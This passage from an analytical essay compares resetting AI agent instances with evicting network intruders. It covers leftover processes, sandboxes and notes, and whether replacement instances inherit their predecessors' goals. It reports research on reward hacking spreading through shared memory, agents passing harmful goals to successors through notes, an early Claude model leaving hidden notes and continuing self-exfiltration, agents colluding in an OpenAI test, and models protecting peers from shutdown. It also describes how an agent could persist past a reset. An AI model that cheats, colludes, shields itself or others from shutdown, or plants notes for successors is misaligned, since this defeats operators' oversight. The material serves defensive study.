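Yan and colleagues then compared Sandman with three open-source systems by starting 300 sandboxes on each and cancelling requests at random moments within ten seconds. Sandman and one of the three, agent-sandbox, left none running. Another, OpenSandbox, left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests. The comparison somewhat favours Sandman, because the team had spent more effort tuning its own system and had given OpenSandbox's sandboxes a lifetime of four hours instead of the default ten minutes. But programs rather than agents requested the sandboxes, so the leftovers cannot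 reflect anything an agent was trying to do.

Files also accumulate. *ThunderAgent* (2026) found that systems for running agents did not delete the container images of finished jobs, so disk use grew in proportion to the number of jobs until it exceeded the machine's capacity.

### Schedules and notes that outlast a session

A scheduled job keeps running after a session ends if something outside the session runs it. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days, during which Flux created a scheduled job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash. The weekly report in the online shop described earlier, which continued after people stopped reading it, is the same kind of leftover.

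Whether a schedule survives can depend on details that users may not know. According to Anthropic's *scheduled tasks* documentation for Claude Code, a task that belongs to a session stops firing when the user closes the terminal. If the user resumes the session, most unexpired tasks come back. If the user moves the session to the background instead, its repeating tasks continue without a terminal. Schedules created in the cloud or in the desktop app do not depend on a session.

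Recurring session tasks expire seven days after they are created. Anthropic says this "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Nobody has to judge why a loop is still running, so the limit also ends loops that somebody hoped would go unnoticed, unless somebody creates them again.

A deleted note can survive in a saved transcript, as well as in the summaries and cached copies mentioned earlier. *Ring-0 by Default* found that all three agents loaded a note from a memory file into the model's input at the next session. When the researchers deleted the file, the text remained in the session's transcript. Fetched web content also stayed in the transcript in all 15 runs. All three agents reload the transcript when a user resumes a session, so a deleted note can return to the model's input.

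A surviving copy can make an agent look dishonest. In another part of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher pressed Ash to delete the names of people it had written about without their consent. Ash removed the names from its memory file and daily logs and said "the record is gone". The context of the current session still held the whole conversation, and a second researcher caught Ash in a contradiction, because it had acknowledged in a private conversation that it knew the first researcher. Ash's explanation of the difference between its stored memory and its current context was accurate, but the researchers thought it looked like evasion. An investigator who expects concealment could easily read the surviving copy as evidence of it.

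### Looking for what an instance created

Investigators use catalogues of attacker techniques to find places that would give an intruder a way back in, such as start-up folders, login scripts, system services, new accounts and extra keys. This search would probably find Flux's job, because scheduled jobs are a familiar hiding place, but it is poorly suited to finding some other leftovers. An orphaned test process has no start-up entry, so restarting the machine would end it for good. An eviction that restarts every computer would therefore remove it without anyone having found it. A rented sandbox on another company's platform would survive the restart, and it might not involve a new account, an extra key or any change to the operator's machines.

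A more direct method is to keep a *creation record*, a list of everything each instance creates. Each entry gives the item, its location, the instance and task that it belongs to, and its expiry time. Let $C$ be the items that the record lists for an instance, $E$ the items that exist after the reset, and $K$ the items that somebody has decided to keep. The recorded leftovers are then

$$L = (C \cap E) \setminus K$$

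An item goes in $L$ whether it survived because of a crash, a failed deletion or a deliberate trick, and the calculation treats all three cases the same.

| Leftover | Search by attacker technique | Search from a creation record |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaned process | Likely to miss it, because it has no start-up entry | Finds it if the record covers child processes |
| Rented sandbox | Likely to miss it, because it is on another company's platform | Finds it by the provider's identifier |
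| Scheduled job | Likely to find it | Finds it, and expiry limits how long it runs |
| Deleted note | Likely to miss the copy in an old transcript | Finds it only if the record also lists copies |

The record has to be reliable even when software fails. If an agent creates a sandbox and crashes before writing the entry, the sandbox is missing from the list. Sandman deals with a similar problem by attaching a unique identifier to each request before sending it. If the platform returns an error, the service looks for the sandbox by name and deletes it only if the identifier matches. The service also remains responsible for clean-up after the program that requested the sandbox has given up, and it repeats each deletion until the platform confirms it. As a fallback, each sandbox records the training job that owns it, so the platform can remove the sandbox when that job ends. No sandbox remained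 in any of the 25 trials in which the researchers deliberately caused faults.

Even so, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Sandman does not regularly search for sandboxes without an owner, so one that escaped by a route nobody foresaw would remain. Such a search would look for $E \setminus C$, the items that exist but are in no record. Each of these either reveals a fault in the record or is something an agent or a person created without recording it. These items most deserve a security investigation, and there should be far fewer of them than items that survived a reset.

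The agent should not keep the record. *Ring-0 by Default* found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when running without permission checks. It also found that agents' long-running background tasks had "no unified registry or teardown", so there was no existing list to use instead. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design separate from Sharma and Shah's system of almost the same name, would give this work to software that manages the agent. When an agent ends, that software would cancel its outstanding requests, revoke its tokens, close its sessions and save a final audit entry.

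Expiry protects against faults in the record, provided that the service hosting an item enforces the limit. If a provider ends every sandbox after ten minutes, the sandbox stops even if the agent's shutdown code never runs and the operator forgets about it. Short limits can also end something that people still rely on, as the shop's backup account showed. Someone therefore has to be able to renew an item, and that should be a person or service that would notice if the item were no longer needed.

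Accidental leftovers are also easier to find than an intruder's footholds because nobody has tried to hide them. The Cursor user's processes did not appear in the editor's terminal panel, but an ordinary process list showed them under their real names, with the commands the agent had run. An intruder might have given them the name of a system service. An operator can find many leftovers by comparing lists of running processes, scheduled jobs and the provider's active sandboxes with what should be there. But somebody still has to check, and the user noticed only because a new computer had become slow and its fans were running at full speed.

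### Assuming that every leftover is hostile

A security team could reply that it does not matter why an agent left something running. If responders treat everything that survives a reset as a foothold and remove it, they will also remove what was left by accident. They might delete a few harmless things, but they will not be fooled by an agent that only appears careless.

The reply is right that intent is hard to observe. An agent that wanted to keep running could start a background process and let its session close, leaving the same evidence as the bug in Cursor. It could also make a more durable change by editing its own settings files, which agents load at the start of every session. All three agents in *Ring-0 by Default* could do this when running without permission checks. The paper compares these files to the start-up entries that intruders use on ordinary computers, but it did not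 test whether an agent would edit them to preserve itself. Neither of the October studies measured how often agents leave things behind on purpose, so neither rules out that some do.

The intent behind a leftover process may also come from someone other than the agent. The person who asked Ash to watch the file did not own the agent, and the researchers warn that a malicious user could exploit the same behaviour to consume an owner's resources. An accident can also become harmful later, as when later agents reused key material in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. It is safer to assume hostility when an agent has already misused its access, or when an item has a false name or is missing from the record.

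The rule has weaknesses when applied generally. It covers what responders do with an item once they have found it, so it does not help them find a sandbox they never thought to look for. It may even narrow the search by drawing attention to the places an intruder would choose.

The comparison with intruders also suggests the wrong repair. Keeping an intruder out usually means fixing a vulnerability or a permission, but most leftovers come from faults in how software stops. Of the 122 repairs that Mastouri and colleagues found, 95 changed only the application's code. A team that removes an orphaned process and tightens the agent's permissions may find another orphan after the next run, because the stop command still does not work.

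The assumption's most serious weakness is that acting on it can produce more leftovers. Responders cut an intruder off suddenly so the intruder cannot react. Killing an agent without warning prevents its shutdown code from running, so any system that releases its sandboxes only in that code will abandon them. Revoking the agent's credentials first can have the same effect, because the shutdown code may need them to close the sandbox through the provider. When there is no sign of hostility, an operator should let the agent finish its clean-up. For LangGraph's production server, that means raising Docker's shutdown limit from ten seconds to at least 180. All eight deployments that Mastouri and colleagues could assess had kept the ten-second default.

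An operator who depends on the agent's own clean-up code must either give the agent three minutes, which is a long time if it might be hostile, or leave whatever it rented running. If a record of what the agent created is stored outside it, the operator can kill the agent at once and then use separate credentials to release everything in the record.

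## Resets are routine and breaches are rare

An eviction can take an organisation offline for days and occupy its most experienced staff. Serious breaches are rare for most organisations, but an operator may reset agents thousands of times a day, so rarity can't justify the same effort for a reset. At that rate, even if each reset has only a small chance of leaving something behind, leftovers will appear regularly, and nobody can investigate each reset by hand.

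### How often each happens

The UK technology department's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) found that 43% of businesses, and 69% of large businesses, had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Phishing was by far the most common kind, and 51% of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. Only 1% of businesses reported a ransomware attack, and 3% were victims of a cyber crime other than phishing. The survey excludes intrusions that nobody noticed, but most of the incidents it counts would not require evicting an intruder.

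Intruders can stay in a network for a long time. Security firms call the number of days between an intruder's entry and its detection dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days, up from 11, for the 2025 incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90. Mandiant (2026) links the overall rise to a subset of intruders who hide for longer, often in network-edge devices that security software does not monitor.

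The detailed counts for agents come from companies that train them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, where one unit of about 160 machines runs roughly 3 million sandboxes a day. The median lifetime was 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 for small virtual machines, though one in a hundred lasted more than three hours. The platform automatically reclaims a sandbox when its time limit passes.

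Only some sandbox replacements reset an agent. Amazon's Sandman service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. Yan and colleagues list about 1.2 million in which agents worked, or about 88,000 a day. The other 1.9 million were only for testing what the agents had produced.

These counts cover training and evaluation, so they do not show how often businesses reset their deployed agents. Dwell time also does not show how often an eviction misses a foothold. Anyone comparing failure rates therefore has to assume both figures.

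### The leftovers of 2,000 resets a day

As an illustration, suppose an operator resets 2,000 instances a day. Each reset has a 0.5% chance of leaving one leftover, and a leftover lasts 30 days before somebody removes it. The average number in existence is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they last:

$$N = 2{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 30 = 300$$

If every leftover expires after one day, the average falls to 10, as it would if resets were thirty times more reliable. Expiry does not prevent any leftovers, but it is usually much easier to arrange.

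The chance that all 2,000 resets on a given day are clean is $0.995^{2000}$, or about 0.004%, so the operator should expect some to fail every day. If an organisation carries out one eviction every two years, with a 30% chance of missing a foothold, it has a 70% chance of getting through those two years without a failure.

| Over two years | Evictions | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Number carried out | 1 | 1,460,000 |
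| Chance that each one fails | 30% | 0.5% |
| Average number of failures | 0.3 | 7,300 |
| Chance of no failures | 70% | Practically zero |

The operator would need to cut the failure rate to about one in 5,600 resets to have a 70% chance of getting through a single day without a failure.

The average of 300 holds even if failures come in clusters, but the 0.004% is correct only if they are independent. Real failures often share a cause. For example, one fault in an early version of Sandman left thousands of sandboxes running. Clustering would give the operator more clean days and some much worse ones.

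The 0.5% is also a guess. Yan and colleagues measured something similar when they reused sandboxes for testing code. After each use, Sandman restored the sandbox and compared its files, software packages and processes with a record made when it was new. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, the check led to a fresh sandbox in 8 of 64,199 cases. On another set, SWE-Gym, it did so in 593 of 2,505 (23.7%), mostly because of files left by software builds or changes to package information. At 2,000 resets a day, the first rate would mean one failure every four days and the second more than 470 a day. These sandboxes ran tests rather than agents, but the gap suggests that an operator can't assume a failure rate measured elsewhere will apply to their own system.

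### Counting failures

If each reset took an hour of expert time, the resets would require 250 experts working eight-hour days. Routine clean-up therefore has to be automatic, using creation records and expiry. Experts can then design the clean-up and investigate anything left unexplained.

Operators can also estimate the failure rate of resets much more precisely than that of evictions, because resets happen far more often. If an operator repairs the clean-up software and the next 2,000 resets leave nothing behind, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15%, provided that failures are independent and the checks would have found them. After one clean eviction, the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 95%. If a repair cuts leftovers from ten a day to five, the operator should see the difference within a week or two. A team that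 carries out one eviction every two years could work for decades without detecting that its failure rate had halved.

Yan and colleagues tested their clean-up by interrupting the creation and deletion of sandboxes at 25 different points. They repeated each case with four versions of the code, for 4,000 trials in all. The final version left no sandbox without an owner in its 1,000 trials. It also never deleted the unrelated sandbox included in every trial to catch clean-up that removed too much. An alternative version that deleted the sandbox after any error removed somebody else's in all 40 trials where two requests used the same name. The trials used a simulated control system, so they do not show how often such faults occur in production.

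A reset can pass or fail only if somebody has stated what it should clear. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* reviewed the public documents for ten agent tests. All ten at least partly described a reset or the state they deliberately kept. But seven did not fully state what the reset covered or how anyone verified it, and six did not explain what happened to work still running when a test ended. Only one reviewer classified the documents, and the organisations may have unpublished safeguards.

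The same paper reports an experiment showing that a reset can restore every task file and still let one run affect the next. One run asked a shared service to change a value after a delay, and a second run began with fresh task files. The late change altered the second run's result in all 150 pairs that had a delay. When the researchers waited for the change to finish, restored the service and checked its value before starting the second run, none of 200 pairs was affected. The researchers chose the delays, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

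### An agent can expect the reset

Responders keep an eviction secret so that the intruder cannot prepare, but routine resets are predictable. Software makers publish their time limits, and researchers who reset coding agents every hour sent them a message five minutes beforehand. An agent trained in thousands of short-lived sandboxes might also learn to expect the end of a session, though this is conjecture.

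An agent warned of a reset could save its work and close what it had opened, but it could also put something where the reset would not reach it. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* cites a UK AI Security Institute report in which one agent left instructions and other material that agents in later test runs found and used. This shows that material can pass from one run to another, but not that the agent left it because it expected a reset.

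Random timing would restore little of the surprise. An agent that expects a reset at some point in the next hour can prepare in the first minute. Sudden stops also skip clean-up code, which creates more leftovers. A safer design is a reset that works even when the agent knows about it, with records, time limits and clean-up credentials that the agent cannot change.

Scheduled resets have one security advantage, which is that they give an agent no sign that anyone suspects it. An intruder whose password stops working, by contrast, may realise that the defenders have noticed the intrusion. An operator with doubts about an instance can therefore remove it at the next scheduled reset, as long as that reset is soon and the instance cannot do serious harm before then.

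### Conditions for a safe teardown

Automatic clean-up needs rules for when it may destroy a sandbox. *TenonAgent* sets out a detailed list, although its purpose is to free memory without losing an agent's work. Its controller applies fixed checks between one action and the next, and does not ask a language model to judge. It destroys the sandbox only if:

- the agent's conversation and progress are stored outside the sandbox
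- the last action and every process it started have ended
- the next action does not need a background service, an open connection or a live command session
- every file that must survive is in a designated directory, and the controller has saved those files and its record for rebuilding.

If any check fails, the controller keeps the sandbox. If the controller destroys the sandbox but cannot rebuild it, it must keep the agent waiting and retry from the saved record. Otherwise, the agent might continue with files missing.

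The second condition is hard to meet. Sandman stops a command and its child processes as a group, which worked fully in seven of eight test scenarios. In the eighth, a child process survived because it had started its own session. Sandman then found it by comparing the sandbox with its original state, and killed it during restoration.

Some requests to outside services cannot be cancelled when an agent ends. For those, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* recommends that the managing software record either an action that would compensate for the request's effect or a limited plan for repairing it.

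*TenonAgent*'s rule of keeping the sandbox when in doubt protects the agent's work but is poor for security. One forgotten background server would keep a sandbox running, and an agent trying to avoid a reset could start one deliberately. An operator concerned about access should treat a failed check as a reason to cut the sandbox's network connection and revoke its credentials, while keeping its files for inspection.

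### Older systems built on routine restarts

Engineers were restarting healthy software on a schedule long before AI agents. Programs that run for a long time can slow down or crash as they leak memory, fail to release files and accumulate errors in their data. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) proposed stopping a program gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. For a server meant to run continuously, the paper recommended regular restarts when the server was least busy.

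Restarts have a cost, so later work looked for the best interval. Dohi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, extended the 1995 model to find the schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time. A much simpler calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each restart costs $c$, faults build up at a rate of $a$ per hour, and each fault costs $h$ per hour until the next restart clears it. Restarting every $T$ hours then has an average hourly cost of

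$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{ahT}{2}$$

This is lowest when $T = \sqrt{2c/(ah)}$. If restarts become a hundred times less disruptive, the best interval is ten times shorter. An organisation that must disconnect its network to evict an intruder will do so rarely, but it can replace a sandbox after every task.

Software rejuvenation is more like a routine reset than eviction is, because it deals with accidental decay and gives the program time to shut down properly.

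A restart cannot repair the program's code, however. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* distinguishes transient faults from deterministic ones. A transient fault depends on passing conditions, such as a shortage of memory, and often disappears after a restart. A deterministic fault returns whenever the same code runs under the same conditions, and a restart loads the same code. In a check of Sandman, all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could reach it, because the software that created them had applied the label without installing the block. Recreating the sandboxes with the same software would have left the same gap. Yan and colleagues changed the software so that it applies the label only if it installs the block. A successor instance on the same model may likewise repeat its predecessor's behavior.

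Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, in work published in 2000 and 2002, used routine restarts against attackers as well as accidents. Their method, proactive recovery, protects a service that runs as several copies, or replicas, on separate machines. The service gives correct answers as long as no more than $f$ of its $3f+1$ replicas are faulty, including any that an attacker controls. With four replicas, for example, it can tolerate one faulty replica. Because $f$ replicas may never reply, the service has to work with only $2f+1$ answers. Up to $f$ of those could be wrong, since the replicas that haven't replied may just be slow, but the $f+1$ correct answers would still outnumber them.

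Without restarts, a patient attacker could take over the replicas one at a time. Castro and Liskov therefore restarted each replica regularly, even when nobody suspected it was faulty. Recovery was started by a timer that the replica's ordinary software could not override. The replica then rebooted from a trusted copy, replaced its keys and checked its data against that of the other replicas. As a result, any number of replicas could fail over the system's life, as long as no more than $f$ were faulty within the same window of time.

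This guarantee depends on the replicas failing independently. If all four run the same flawed code, an attacker who knows the flaw can take over two of them again soon after they restart. Several instances of one model have the same problem. Most agents also act alone, with no replicas to outvote a bad action before it takes effect. An operator can adopt the independent timer, the trusted starting copy and the fresh keys, but these measures alone do not provide the guarantee.

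### Organisations that face intrusions every day

The difference in frequency between resets and breaches may be only one of degree, because large organisations deal with intrusions all the time. Nelson and colleagues write that when NIST published its previous guide in 2012, incidents were relatively rare and recovery usually took a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

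Much of this daily work already resembles a routine reset. Security staff delete a phishing email, replace a password or wipe a laptop, often with automatic tools. They use these tools partly because intruders move quickly. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to another group, and Kutscher reports that the median time before this happens fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No investigator can finish in that time, so frequent intrusions also push security teams towards automatic responses.

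Full evictions remain far less common than resets. An organisation that carried out one every month would complete 24 in two years and, with a 30% chance of a miss each time, fail about seven times. The operator in the example would have 7,300 leftovers in the same period. Recovery from a serious incident now takes longer than it used to, which makes it even harder to put the expert effort of an eviction into every reset. An operator can still make that effort when an agent has misused its access, provided that ordinary leftovers do not trigger the same response.

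## The instance that replaces a reset agent may share its goals

The comparison's fourth premise is that the next user of the system does not share the evicted party's aims. That is true when an organisation's own staff resume using a system after an intruder is evicted, but if an agent had a reason to use a stolen password or cheat on a test, the instance that replaces it may have the same reason.

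### Where shared goals come from

Successive instances can share a goal because they have the same weights, because they have the same task, or because the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. Instances with the same weights have the same tendencies from training. The task includes the operator's instructions and whatever counts as success, so an agent that can pass a test only by cheating has an incentive to cheat, whichever model it runs on. The writing that a later instance inherits includes memory files, saved transcripts and messages left on other services.

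| Depth of reset | Same weights | Same task | Inherited records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the context | Remain | Remains | Removes the conversation but not stored notes |
| Kill the process | Remain | Remains | Removes what only the running program held |
| Destroy the sandbox | Remain | Remains | Removes files inside it, unless the operator saved them |
| Revoke credentials and delete resources | Remain | Remains | Removes notes on outside services, if the operator finds them |
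| Withdraw the model | Removed | Remains | Remain |

None of the five depths of reset changes the task, because the operator supplies it again at the start of the next run. An operator who suspects that the task is the problem has to rewrite it.

How much a successor inherits through records depends on the product. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found that five of them, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, keep no memory between sessions. By contrast, Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions, and OpenCode stores every message and tool output in a database.

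Some systems deliberately carry records over to a new model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent's identity, memory and pending work survive a change of model, and each new session rebuilds its context from those records.

### What it means to share a goal

Two students taking different exams each want to pass. Their goals are of the same kind, and both might cheat, but neither gains anything if the other passes. Philosophers call such goals agent-relative because each refers to the person who has it. A teacher who wants every student to pass has an agent-neutral goal, and two teachers with that goal want the same outcome.

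Sharing a goal is different from cooperating. The students could trade answers just to pass their own exams, and the teachers could work towards the same outcome without ever meeting.

After a reset, the successor usually gets its predecessor's task, so goals of the same kind often lead to the same outcome. Suppose an instance stored a stolen database password in a script because the task seemed to need it. A successor that cares only about finishing its own task will still find the password useful. An operator can therefore expect trouble even without evidence that instances are loyal to one another.

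An instance that cares only about its own run has no reason to leave a hidden key for a successor, since the run will end before anyone uses the key. If it leaves one on purpose, it cares about something beyond its own run, or somebody told it to leave the key.

### Why a fault might recur

The case for expecting trouble from a successor can be put as a short argument:

1. The same model in the same situation tends to act alike.
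2. A reset restores the situation.
3. Therefore, the behaviour that led to the reset tends to recur.

A replacement agent may share the goals of the one that was reset, much as flawed code keeps its faults when restarted, but agents vary more from run to run than ordinary programs do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so they could pass it only by writing code to trick it, which the instructions forbade. In the first round of a team experiment, before agents had any teammate's work to copy, 133 of 408 cheated, although all of them ran on the same model.

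The first premise therefore lets us predict how often replacements will misbehave. If a third of instances cheat, a cheater's replacement has a one-in-three chance of cheating too. Operators tend to reset instances that misbehaved, so the replacements will behave better on average than the instances they replaced, even if the reset fixed nothing. An operator who tries one replacement and sees it behave well could wrongly conclude that the reset fixed the problem.

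Deleting one sentence from a task may reduce cheating more than any of the five depths of reset. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, agents in teams with an empty record of past work cheated in 4 of 68.

The choice of model also mattered. After seeing one teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 96% of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Switching models may therefore remove a fault or introduce a worse one.

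The second premise fails when the fault came from the old context. A reset brings back the operator's instructions but not the hours of conversation in which an instance may have picked up a bad habit. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

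This is good evidence that a fresh instance can be free of its predecessor's fault. Clearing the context removed most of the effect of having seen the cheat, and the remaining seven points could be chance if the groups were the study's typical size. If most faults come from the context, an operator who replaces the model or rewrites the task after every incident will waste a lot of work. But about a third of the fresh agents still cheated, for reasons that clearing the context could not remove. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the share that a reset removes could be quite different for other faults.

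### Drift that carries over in a transcript

A successor loses this protection if it receives the old conversation, as it does when an operator resumes a session from a saved transcript. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied what happens then. Goal drift is a departure from the goal in an agent's instructions. In a simulated hedge fund, agents had to maximise profit while messages urged them to favour the environment. The researchers measured drift as

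$$D = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{G - M}{T}$$

where $G$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $M$ is the money in stocks that go against it, and $T$ is the total budget. Drift is 0 when all the money follows the goal and 1 when none of it does.

*Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study using the same simulation, found drift in every agent it tested. By 2026, all the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the original goal.

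Most models recovered in a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in a hospital emergency room. The takeover experiments also used transcripts from one weak model, and the agents had only two goals to choose between. The results show that some models continue a predecessor's drift when they can read the full transcript, but they don't show what a successor does without it.

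In a further test, the researchers changed the instructions partway through from maximising profit to reducing emissions, but left each model's own conversation in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. An operator who corrects an agent's task should therefore also clear its context.

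### Notes written for a later instance

An instance can also choose what to leave in its notes. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent with a harmful goal it cannot yet act on will pass the goal to a later agent. They ran 20 two-session scenarios on 11 models. In the first session, the operator's instructions gave the agent a harmful goal, but the agent lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to carry it out. In the second, a fresh agent with neutral instructions and an unrelated task could carry it out. The sessions shared only a memory that the first agent could add to.

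In one scenario, the first agent's instructions led it to see a folder of documents as a security threat. It had only read access, so it left a note. The second agent's job was to save some code changes, which gave it permission to delete files. It read the note and deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating procedures.

The second agent carried out the goal it inherited through the first agent's notes in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, and in 18% when those instructions described only what the first agent cared about. The notes could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work. They also worked when a weaker model wrote them for a more capable one, so withdrawing a model would not have protected its replacement.

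Das and colleagues also tested two defences on 156 pairings of scenario and model. Without a defence, agents passed the goal on in 71% of runs. When another language model checked each note, they did so in 34%. When the researchers removed the memory tool, agents wrote the goal to ordinary files and passed it on in 11%. An operator who clears memory therefore needs to check the files too.

These percentages do not show how often deployed agents leave such notes. The researchers supplied every bad goal, and some instructions also told the agent to record it for later sessions. When they removed the bad goal from the first agent's instructions, nothing passed to the second agent. The second agent may not have shared the goal, since it could have been following a note it treated as trustworthy.

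An earlier report described similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), as quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, the outside testing organisation Apollo Research saw an early version of the model leave hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. The testers had used instructions that invited this kind of reasoning, and thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice.

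Another passage from the card, quoted by the software developer Willison, describes tests in which the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of the company's servers and generally continued. Anthropic interpreted this as too much deference to the user, who in these tests was a past instance of the model. If that is right, a successor can continue a predecessor's plan because it treats the plan as an instruction.

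Notes can also pass on mistakes that nobody meant to spread. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, had a user make a questionable claim in one chat, then asked related questions in a new session where the agent had only its saved notes. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Some of this gap may arise because agents save the claims they already find convincing. In 38.8% of runs, the note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had. The claims concerned opinions, facts and working methods, so the study provides little evidence about whether an agent would pass on its own goals.

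Notes lose information as well. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents in which each one left a written account for the next. A chain of eight agents got only about as far as a single agent that kept its experience over four attempts. Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous one. A habit that an agent mentions in passing may therefore fade over several resets, but a clear instruction should survive if nobody rewrites it.

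Deleting every record can bring back faults that earlier instances had learned to avoid. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved, and nothing in the code showed which. Fresh agents without memory chose the wrong module every time, while fresh agents with a note of the team's decision never did. Each condition had only five runs, but the reason for the difference is clear, because the agents without memory could only guess.

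An operator should therefore try to keep the lesson and remove the bad example. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that agents picked up cheating from a shared memory of earlier solutions and their results, at rates that varied by model. Marking a cheat as rejected may not be enough. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings that named the faulty test and the rule worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. The agents read these warnings in a team chat, so the same words in a memory file might work less well.

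Selective deletion is easier if the operator knows where each note came from. Microsoft recommends labelling every memory entry with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version, and keeping enough history to restore an earlier state. The operator could then remove what an instance wrote after it began to misbehave and keep its earlier notes.

### Instances that help one another

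The July 2026 incident provides unusually detailed evidence about cooperation between instances. OpenAI had meant to keep agents apart during a hacking test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on one internal model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and a large archive of messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

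One exchange closely resembled a handover after a reset. An agent with an impossible task had spent hours looking for a way to cheat when a second agent, with the same task and a much larger budget, introduced itself. The first agent sent over its notes. The second agent thought of the first as its predecessor, took over the research, and went on to coordinate hundreds of other agents.

Some agents also took risks for the others. They tried to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version. If an attempt failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its own task. This suggests concern for other agents' results, though several of the agents that volunteered believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose.

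Most agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, did so for reasons connected to their own task. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the system that would score them, and only 21 as wanting to help other agents or return a favour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

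The agents mostly had the same kind of goal, and they cooperated because one method of cheating could help them all. Training may also have contributed, since a researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. The agents ran at the same time and could answer each other's questions. A successor that starts after its predecessor has gone, with no messages to read, has much less opportunity to cooperate.

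Other experiments test whether a model will protect another agent from shutdown. Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that some models do, and *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes an independent attempt to repeat the main results with five models. In some scenarios, a model had to grade a second agent that would be shut down if it scored too low. In others, it managed a server holding the second agent's weights. A record of past work described the second agent as a good, neutral or bad partner. The models favoured the second agent, and did so more strongly when the record was good. The effect was in the same direction as in the original study in most scenarios, but its size sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points.

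The replication then replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested showed no significant difference between protecting the person and protecting the agent, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The experiments measured whether a model would spare another agent, not whether it would take up that agent's goals. But they suggest that a favourable record could make a successor protective of another agent, so operators should treat such records with the same care as other inherited notes.

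### Finding the cause with fresh runs

After resetting an agent that misbehaved, an operator needs to know whether the fault came from the old context or from something the new instance shares with the old one. The operator can test this by starting several fresh instances without the old records and observing what they do.

Suppose that fresh runs misbehave 1% of the time if the cause was the old context, and 30% of the time if it was the model or the task. Suppose also that the operator begins by thinking the two explanations equally likely. After $n$ clean runs, the probability that the model or task is to blame is

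$$P = \frac{0.70^n}{0.70^n + 0.99^n}$$

Five clean runs reduce the probability of shared goals from 50% to about 15%, and nine reduce it to below 5%. If the agent misbehaves in the first fresh run, the probability rises to $0.30/(0.30+0.01)$, or about 97%, so one bad run is stronger evidence than five clean ones.

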